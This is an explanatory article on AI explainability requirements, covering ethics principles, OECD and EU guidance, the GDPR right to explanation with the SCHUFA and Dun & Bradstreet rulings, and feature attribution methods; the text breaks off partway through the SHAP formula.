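# Explainability requirements for AI: from feature attribution to language-model self-explanation

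## What the explicability principle asked for

Explainability requirements are laws and ethical principles under which whoever builds or uses an AI system must be able to explain its results. They multiplied around 2018, when committees in several countries were writing ethics codes for AI and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank's software scores her application below the cut-off, and the bank rejects it by letter. The requirements were meant to ensure that if she writes back to ask why, the bank can explain the result.

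What the bank can tell her depends on the kind of software it uses. Credit scoring is a typical task for a classifier, a model that takes a fixed set of inputs, called features, and returns one label or score. Her features might be monthly income, existing debts, years in her current job, missed payments and postcode. Some classifiers are simple enough to read. If the bank uses a short scorecard that adds and subtracts points, a clerk can see where she lost them. Others combine the features through thousands or millions of learned numbers, and not even the engineers who trained the model can read a reason from those numbers. Such a model is called opaque, or a "black box". To answer her, the bank then needs a post-hoc explanation, which comes from applying another method after the score is out to work out what mattered. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's blog that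 gives its writers' own views, recommends picking a readable model where possible. However, opaque models are often more accurate.

The bank could give a language model the woman's whole file, ask whether to lend to her, and then ask for the reasons. The model will give reasons in good prose. This text is a self-explanation, and it may look just like a letter from a loan officer.

Any of these explanations can lack faithfulness, plausibility or both. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is faithful. If the bank's letter gives the woman's short time in her job as the reason for her low score, when the real reason was her postcode, the letter is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every number inside the model would have the opposite fault, because it would be accurate but useless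 to her.

### Forty-seven principles into five

"Explicability" in this sense comes from AI4People, a project that the European institute Atomium-EISMD launched in February 2018, with a scientific committee of 12 experts under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, merged six existing lists of principles rather than writing a new one from scratch. These were the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineering association IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, five principles from a UK House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups. Together they gave 47 principles. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, explain that this count leaves out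 five of Asilomar's 23 principles, because those concern the conduct of research, and includes only three of the Partnership's eight tenets.

They then compared the 47 with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (distribute benefits fairly). Most of the material fitted, but none of the four covered the demand to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, so they added explicability as a fifth principle. It combines intelligibility, which means that people can find out how a system works, with accountability, which means that they can find out who must answer for it.

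In both papers, the argument that AI needs a principle medicine had managed without rests on the roles of doctor and patient. With AI, people may be in either position. A small fraction of humanity designs the systems, and nearly everyone else lives with the results, often without being able to see how they are produced. The woman at the bank is in the patient's position, and she has never met the people who designed the system.

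The six source documents share a concern but vary in the terms they use for it. Asilomar uses "transparency", the House of Lords committee "intelligibility", and the Partnership "understandable and interpretable". For the Commission's ethics advisers, the 2018 paper gives the term as "accountability" and the 2019 paper as "transparency". Neither paper quotes a term from the Montreal Declaration, though both count all six documents as making the demand. Explicability is therefore Floridi and Cowls's combination of two demands, intelligibility and accountability, and an organization can meet one without the other. A bank might name the manager who answers for its lending software but not know why the software refused a given customer. Or it might publish a full account of the model but blame a supplier when something goes wrong.

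Floridi and colleagues meant the new principle to support the other four. Society cannot tell whether lending software does good or harm unless someone understands what it does. People cannot sensibly choose to hand lending decisions to software without knowing how it would decide in their place, and they cannot hold anyone accountable for an unjust refusal without some idea of why it happened. Ursin and co-authors have since raised the question of whether explicability is a separate principle, since it may not be one if it only serves the other four. Floridi and Cowls also specified two audiences that one explanation will rarely suit: non-experts such as patients and business customers, and experts such as product designers and engineers.

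The 2018 paper ends with 20 practical recommendations. It mentions decisions about creditworthiness and parole as everyday cases where a "black box" mentality leads to a loss of responsibility. Floridi and colleagues wanted a framework that would let individuals get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of the decision-making process, especially when the consequences were unwelcome, and they expected each industry to need its own version. They also wanted courts to be able to scrutinise algorithmic decisions, if necessary by making companies disclose commercially sensitive information, and they wanted audits to catch unfair bias. For redress they suggested an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints process modelled on freedom-of-information requests, and compulsory liability insurance for some classes of product. They thought any form of redress would probably rely on the framework for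 explanations, in which case a failure of explanation would also undermine redress.

### The EU guidelines, and what to do when there is no explanation

Floridi was also a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which, according to Floridi and Cowls, largely adopted their framework. The guidelines are based on the principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

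The group wanted organisations to be open about what their systems can do and what they are for, and to make decisions explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. It reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information. When a system significantly affects someone's life, that person should be able to demand a suitable explanation. The explanation should be timely and fit the reader's expertise, whether they are a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The group also asked organisations to explain their own part, including why they use the system and how far it shapes their decisions.

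TheLM words "as far as possible" matter because the group conceded that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of input factors contributed to it. For these black-box cases, it accepted substitutes such as traceability (records of the data and steps behind an output), auditability (a system that others can examine) and clear communication about the system's capabilities, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. In the group's view, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how much damage a wrong output would do.

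Suppose the concession is applied to the refused loan. The bank tells the woman that it cannot say why she scored as she did, but it keeps good logs and an outside auditor checks the model every year. The auditor may well discover that the model marks down everyone in her part of town, which would protect applicants in general. But these substitutes still give her nothing to dispute in her own file, and the group's own reason for wanting explanations was that people need them to dispute decisions.

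The guidelines were voluntary. To put them into practice, the expert group turned them into a self-assessment checklist and presented the final version in July 2020. The European Commission describes the checklist as a tool for developers and deployers.

### The OECD principle before and after generative AI

Governments took up the idea in May 2019, when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 42 countries had signed up to it by the time Floridi and Cowls wrote. It is a political commitment with no legal force. Its principle on transparency and explainability calls on "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active part in building or running a system, to provide "meaningful information" about that system.

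The OECD revised this principle in May 2024. Its members kept the opening and rewrote the part about explanations.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Results covered | Prediction, recommendation or decision | Prediction, content, recommendation or decision |
| What to explain | The factors, and the logic that "served as the basis" | Sources of data or input, factors, processes "and/or" logic that "led to" the result |
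| Whom this information serves | People adversely affected, so that they can challenge the result | Everyone affected, so that they can understand the result |
| Conditions | Appropriate to the context and the state of the art | The same, and also "where feasible and useful" |
| What a challenge rests on | Plain information on the factors and logic | Information that enables a challenge, of no stated kind |

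The OECD added the word "content" to cover generative AI. It first put the word into its definition of an AI system in November 2023, to make clear that the recommendation covers systems that generate text, images and the like, and added it to the principle six months later. A rule first written for predictions and decisions now also applied to a paragraph from a chatbot. The OECD did not adapt the rest of the sentence, so AI actors are still to explain content by its inputs, factors, processes or logic, much as they would explain a credit score.

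The revision helps the woman at the bank a little but weakens her position overall. Under the 2019 wording, she should have been able to challenge the refusal using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the 2024 wording, everyone affected should get such information, whether or not the result hurt them, but only where providing it is feasible and useful. She should still get information that lets her challenge the refusal, without that condition, but the wording no longer specifies what this information must contain. A bank with an opaque model could read the two clauses together and conclude that it owes her only an appeals form and a general description of its process.

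It is unclear from the stated reasons whether anyone intended this. When the OECD (2024) announced the revision, it cited the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI. In its report to ministers the month before, the OECD (2024) had found broad agreement that transparency and explainability matter, but also difficulty in putting them into practice. It had proposed "some clarifications" about what information AI actors should give. The report's discussion of this principle contains no argument for a feasibility condition. The condition could matter a great deal for language models, because their size and complexity make it very hard to establish why one gave a particular answer.

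A smaller change, from the logic that "served as the basis for" a decision to the logic that "led to" it, may be an accident of drafting. The older phrase could mean the grounds someone would give for the decision, while the newer one sounds like its cause. Taken literally, the newer wording calls more clearly for a faithful explanation, though the same sentence excuses AI actors when they cannot provide one.

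The 2024 revision also moved traceability, which means keeping records that let others analyse an output later, from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. According to the report to ministers, this was because traceability is relevant to every principle and every phase of a system's life. The two halves of explicability are therefore in separate OECD principles.

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* gives guidance on what an explanation should contain. An organisation may name the main factors in a decision, or the "determinant" ones that settled it. It may also describe the data and logic behind the particular result, or explain why a similar case had a different outcome. For the refused applicant, the main factors might be her income and debts, and the determinant factor might be the missed payment that took her below the cut-off. A comparison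 of the two cases would tell her why a colleague on the same salary got the loan. Organisations generally need not publish source code or datasets. According to the guidance, making a system explainable may require reducing the variables to a number that humans can follow, which can reduce accuracy, and the extra expense may fall hardest on small firms. The guidance mentions chatbots only under the duty to tell people that they are dealing with one, and does not cover how to explain a generated paragraph.

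### Five jobs for an explanation

The wordings differ, but the purposes behind them are fairly consistent. An explanation was supposed to do the following.

1. Let the person understand the decision. Both the EU group and the OECD put this in terms of the people affected, so the test is whether the applicant can follow the explanation. A data scientist's approval is not enough.
2. Let the person contest it. This is the purpose that the drafters state most often, and the EU group treated it as the reason for needing the information at all.
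3. Let the person change the next decision. The usual word for what an affected person can do to get a different result is recourse. Support for it in these documents is thin: it follows from the OECD's suggestion that organisations give determinant factors or compare similar cases, but the drafters do not list it as an aim.
4. Expose errors and discrimination. Here the reader is often an auditor or a court, looking at thousands of refusals at once.
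5. Locate responsibility. Someone has to answer for the way the system works, and to compensate people when it does them wrong.

These five purposes require different things of an explanation. A merely plausible letter may make the woman feel that she understands, and for some purposes the bank might be content with that, but it will not help her contest the refusal. If the letter cites her short time in the job and the true cause was her postcode, she will send proof of a permanent contract and the bank will refuse her again. Faithfulness matters even more for finding discrimination, because postcode is the factor a bank would prefer to leave out. Assigning responsibility requires it least, since a regulator can hold the bank liable for its software without anyone knowing how the software works.

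Floridi and colleagues asked for a "factual" explanation, which comes close to asking for a faithful one. But neither they nor the OECD set out how to check that an explanation was true to the model.

### What the drafters took for granted

Most of this wording assumes a system like the credit scorer. The drafters wrote of "factors", as if every system had a list of inputs that an organisation could rank. The bank's classifier has such a list, but a language model that reads the woman's file has her covering letter, her bank statements and the bank's instructions. It is not obvious whether a factor there would be a word, a sentence, the tone of the letter or something else. The OECD blog post makes a similar point about legal summaries. A model may summarise a document accurately while nobody can tell which passages it drew on or what legal knowledge it applied.

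They also assumed a single decision. "Why did you refuse me?" is a manageable question partly because the bank had one clear alternative, which was to say yes. A generated answer may run to several hundred words, any of which could have been different, so there is no single alternative to compare it with. Adding "content" to a list that already included predictions and decisions does not solve this problem.

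Finally, they assumed that someone identifiable had made the decision. The EU group held that people can seek redress only if they can identify the entity accountable for a decision, and Floridi and colleagues wanted accountability clearly allocated to humans or organisations. For the credit scorer, the accountable entity is the bank, or at most the bank and one supplier. Behind a language model there may be a company that trained it, another that built a product on it, and the bank that wrote the instructions. The OECD's 2024 text partly addresses this by calling for co-operation among AI actors, their suppliers and the users of their systems, but the explanation is still meant to come from an organisation or a person. A language model is neither, so when it gives reasons for refusing the loan, the duty to provide meaningful information remains with the bank that passes those reasons on.

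## The right to explanation in data-protection law

The EU already had a binding law on automated decisions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while committees were still drafting ethics principles. The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data and places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A bank in the EU is the controller of its applicants' files, so the woman who was refused a loan can go to a regulator or a court if the bank ignores her. The phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in the regulation, and from 2016 onwards lawyers and computer scientists argued over whether its articles together create such a right. The EU's highest court gave no direct answer until February 2025.

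### Three articles and a recital

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, together with its significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person, for example when the woman fills in the bank's application form. Article 14(2)(g) applies when the controller obtains the data elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can ask for the information herself, including after the refusal.

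The duty applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with them, EU or national law authorises it, or they have explicitly consented. A bank that automates its lending will probably rely on contract or consent. It must then at least let applicants have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. The conditions are much stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

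That list of safeguards does not include an explanation, which is mentioned only in Recital 71. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons for it. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision. It repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The legal force of this right is disputed mainly because those words are in the recital and not in Article 22.

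### Did the right exist?

Goodman and Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, started the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They thought the regulation would in effect let people ask for an explanation of any algorithmic decision about them. They argued that an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the prediction, so that people could tell which features counted most and whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan for someone from a minority. Their paper was short and written more for machine-learning researchers than for lawyers, and it did little to establish which article of the regulation contained the right.

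In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) went through the regulation's articles and found no such right.

1. Explaining how a system works in general is different from explaining one decision. The bank could describe what its software takes into account without telling this applicant why it refused her.
2. Article 22 lists the safeguards that a controller must provide, and an explanation is not among them.
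3. Recital 71 does mention an explanation, but it is not binding. The omission from Article 22 also looks deliberate, because the European Parliament's 2014 draft had an explanation among the binding safeguards, and the negotiators left it only in the recital.
4. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time when the controller obtains the data, normally before there is any decision to explain. The "logic involved" can therefore only be the logic of the system in general.
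5. Article 15 has the same wording, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences". It therefore covers the same general information, even if the person asks after the decision.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded that the General Data Protection Regulation gave people only a right to be informed about how a system works in general. They wanted legislators to add a right to an explanation of individual decisions to the binding text.

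Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They based their argument on Articles 13 to 15, so it does not depend on Recital 71 being binding. They rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If the bank tells the woman how many points its scorecard gives for each answer, she can add up her own points and see why she failed. They also argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is rarely an expert, and should at least allow her to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

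The reply about the scorecard works only if the system is readable. If the model is opaque, an account of its general logic short enough for the applicant to follow will not usually let her work out her own result. The argument from purpose applies to any model, because people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. The Court of Justice later reasoned in much the same way.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, questioned whether the right would help much even if it existed. Article 22 covers only some decisions, and the explanations machine-learning researchers can produce may not be the ones lawyers need. They also warned of a "transparency fallacy", since a right that each person must exercise alone does little for people who lack the time, money or expertise to use it. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the rights to erase data or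 move it to another company, and in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification.

In guidelines they adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, national data-protection regulators asked controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale behind a decision, or the criteria for it, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. They also asked for "real, tangible examples" of the possible effects.

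### SCHUFA: who made the decision?

The Court of Justice had to decide who owes an explanation before it could consider what the explanation must contain. Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency. The agency can then claim that the lender makes the decision. The lender can say that a clerk approved the refusal, and it may not know how the agency calculated the score. If both are right, the applicant has nobody to ask for an explanation.

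After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, about their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the weights of the different factors secret. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to provide the information and the lender would not have it. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

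A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly relies "strongly" on the score, while one that reads the score alongside a full interview may not, and national courts have to decide the cases in between. The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a score. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the judgment did not determine how much "meaningful information about the logic involved" a person can obtain.

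### Dun & Bradstreet: a phone contract for €10 a month

That question arose in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more.

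CK had little information to work with in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The agency had sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to this information, her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding information. The judgment became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city replied that the agency had done enough.

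CK challenged the city's refusal, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to specify what the agency should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency gave CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

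The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the agency was to provide a list of scores that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought this check was essential, because otherwise any controller could send people incorrect information and the right would be meaningless. In February 2022 the Vienna court put a long list of questions to the Court of Justice, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment before answering on 27 February 2025.

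### What the controller must describe

The Court began by comparing the wording in several languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian one that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones that it should be important. The English and German words can refer to either how intelligible or how valuable the information is. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, and it treated "logic" in the same way. The Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish one a word for principles, and the Court's own test combines the two.

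Under that test, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using someone's personal data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the controller used the data. That phrase is not in the corresponding paragraph of the judgment, but it seems hard to explain a procedure without covering this.

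The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) mainly serves to let people express their view and contest a decision under Article 22, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It used Recital 71 to support this reading and found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The right covers both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that Article 22 does not list an explanation and that recitals are not binding. But their conclusion also required Article 15 to be limited to the system in general, and the Court did not accept that limit, which supports Selbst and Powles on the main point.

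The judges also held that a controller cannot comply simply by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise or intelligible enough. The Vienna expert's request for the formula therefore seems misdirected, at least as a way of informing CK, although the Court did not forbid controllers from including a formula alongside a readable explanation.

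A controller also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining a decision. The Court was stricter on this point than the EU's expert group and the OECD, which both made allowances for systems that are hard to explain. Under the judgment, a bank whose software refuses loans without human involvement owes applicants an explanation even if its engineers cannot interpret the model. The Court did not say what happens if no accurate explanation exists. The natural conclusion is that the bank should not leave such decisions to that model, but the Court did not say so expressly.

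### Varying the data

For profiling of the kind CK faced, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible for the agency to tell CK to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank might tell the woman that she would have got the loan with €200 more in monthly income.

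The counterfactual is only a suggestion, and the judgment and the press release give it different weight. According to the press release, such information "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment's phrase is "sufficiently transparent and intelligible", which a company could take to mean that it need provide nothing else. That reading fits badly with the preceding paragraph of the judgment, in which the Court requires that people understand which of their data the controller used. The sentence about €200 is true and easy to follow, but the woman would not learn from it that her postcode had also lowered her score. It seems safer to treat the counterfactual as one way of making an explanation intelligible, and to expect the controller to name the data as well.

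### A true explanation, and how to check it

The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal requirement, because an explanation of some other calculation would not satisfy them, however sensible it sounded. CK had received a description of a calculation that seemed to rate her a good customer, while the operator had received a result that rated her a bad one. The Court considered two possible causes of this discrepancy. If the agency had withheld the profile it sent to the operator, she could demand it under her ordinary right of access to her data. If there had been two different results, the agency had to explain the difference and the procedure behind the real one.

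The Court of Justice said much less about how people could check an explanation. The Vienna court had asked directly whether people must receive enough information to determine whether the decision rested on what the controller told them. The Court of Justice answered this together with the other questions, and its answer contains no such requirement. On verification, it dealt only with the accuracy of the personal data, which a person can check under a different part of Article 15. CK is therefore entitled to a true account of the procedure, but has no clearly stated right to the evidence that would show whether it is true. The expert's list of other scores was meant to supply that evidence, and the Court neither endorsed nor rejected it.

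Regulators are better placed because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain any information from a controller that they need for their work. A regulator could run CK's data through the agency's software and compare the result with the letter she received. It would need staff who can do this and a reason to look at her case.

### Trade secrets

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

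Trade secrets can still limit what a person is told. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. The controller therefore no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. However, the person may receive only part of the information, and a company with a good lawyer can slow the process.

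CK's own case is the best evidence for what Edwards and Veale had feared. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, which still left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to send her. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract. The ruling does now bind other national courts that face the same question, so the next applicant should not have to start from the beginning. (The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, in Article 86, for decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.)

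### The amendments now under negotiation

In November 2025, nine months after the ruling, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the GDPR and other digital laws. It would not change the text of Article 15. The changes that affect explanations are to Article 22 and Article 12(5), the latter of which sets out when a controller may refuse a request or charge for it. Member states negotiated their own version in the Council of the EU. Their draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), differs from the Commission's text on both articles.

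| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with serious effects | A right not to be subject to them, with three exceptions | Allowed, but only in those three cases | A right not to be subject to them, unless one of the three cases applies |
| When a human could have decided instead | Not mentioned | Automation can still be "necessary" for a contract | A recital makes a similar point |
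| Grounds for refusing an access request | Manifestly unfounded or excessive | Also abuse of the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data" | An abusive intention that the controller can demonstrate also counts as excessive |

The Commission's wording of Article 22 keeps the three exceptions but replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with permission to make them under those conditions. In SCHUFA, the Court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so this change would at least invite new litigation. The change to the contract exception would have a more immediate effect. At present the woman could argue that automation is not "necessary" for an €8,000 loan because a clerk could assess it, but under the Commission's wording that argument would fail.

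The Council resisted the change of form from early on. The digital-rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. The May draft restores the right to its familiar form, although its recital still allows a controller to automate a decision that a human could take. The draft also repeats the existing safeguards of human intervention, a hearing and the chance to contest the decision, again without adding an explanation. In June the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, circulated a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), whose list of the GDPR simplifications in the latest text contains nothing on Article 22.

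None of this would directly undo *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the Court found the right in Article 15. The change to access requests is a more serious threat to it. A bank might argue that the woman's purpose is to get a loan, which is "other than the protection" of her data. That argument would be weak, because the Court regards contesting a decision as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h), but it could still delay an answer. The change could also harm workers. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and describes a European Trade Union Institute study which finds that the Commission's proposal would weaken data-protection rights for all workers in the EU.

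The Council of the EU's May draft is narrower. It gives examples of abuse, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. It does not treat repeated requests as automatically excessive. But it also lists requests intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure, and an employer in a lawsuit with a driver might try to use that example. Some governments wanted to let controllers refuse whenever they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. In its June note, the presidency objected that this would affect how people exercise their rights and did not match the Court's latest case law.

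The Council had expected to agree on its position that month. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the industry association AAVIT, Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda. The Council reached agreement on 21 October 2026, the date of the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data and describes new rules on AI training and cookies, but mentions neither Article 15 nor Article 22. The May and June documents therefore indicate the member states' thinking on explanations, but the October wording may differ.

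Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany objected to the lack of an impact assessment, among other things. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the Parliament's industry and civil-liberties committees as jointly responsible. Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin once the Parliament has settled its position. Until they produce a new law, the present articles apply as the Court has interpreted them.

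## How feature attribution scores a decision

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, a bank with an opaque classifier could already choose among several ways of explaining a refusal. The best known were forms of feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, all dating from 2013 to 2017, became standard. Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients need access to a neural network's internals, while LIME and the general form of SHAP work with any classifier the bank can run.

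### Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

Saliency maps come from image recognition, where the inputs are pixels and the output is a score for a label such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case of a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to any one image I it behaves almost as if it were:

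S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the score for the label, b is a constant and w is the gradient, a list of slopes that give the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A computer can find all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training. Simonyan and his co-authors ignored the sign of each slope and arranged the sizes as a picture, which is bright where small changes would affect the score most. The bright areas often covered the object, although the network had learned only from labels for the objects, not their locations. Using these pictures to locate objects in a 2013 contest gave an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

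A saliency calculation for the woman's loan would return a slope for each input, such as her income or debts. Each slope describes only how a small change from her current value would affect the score. Suppose the model lowers the score as debts rise to €20,000 but lowers it no further for larger debts. If she owes €30,000, the slope for debt is zero, and the method gives debt no importance even though her debts may be why she was refused the loan.

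Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this fault. Their method needs a second input, called the baseline, that represents an absence of information. For an image they used a completely black picture. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, measures the slopes along the way, and averages them. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance that the feature moved:

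IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model, x the real input, x′ the baseline and i the feature, while α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Usually, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral. If the path runs from no debts to €30,000, the slope is negative for the first two-thirds and zero after that, so her debts correctly get a negative score.

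The scores also have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Engineers can use this as a simple check, because a sum that doesn't match the difference is a sign that the calculation used too few steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They found that the network reasonably treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Integrated Gradients cannot explain every credit model. Many lenders use large collections of decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another and so has no useful slope.

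### LIME: a simple model fitted near the case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which instead treats the classifier as a black box.

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
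3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
6. Report the simple model's weights as the explanation.

Formally, the explanation ξ(x) is the simple model g that makes the following total as small as possible:

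ξ(x) = argmin over g of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

L measures how badly g imitates the classifier f near the case x, and Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and his co-authors calculated L as the sum of πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² over all the copies, where z is a copy and z′ records which parts it still has. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. Whoever runs LIME has to choose the maximum number of parts in the explanation and σ, which determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

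In the LIME paper's best example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages kept back for testing. LIME's short list of influential words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned from an accident of the data that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

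Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the classifier curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that imitates it faithfully. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that producing a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo note in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that a refused credit applicant may be far from any accepted one, so a straight line that fits the model near the refused applicant may fit badly near the accepted one.

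### SHAP: sharing out the difference

SHAP uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is taking part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the output to expect from the model if only the inputs in S are known. With no inputs known, this is the average output, which they call the base value. The score for input i is then

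φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

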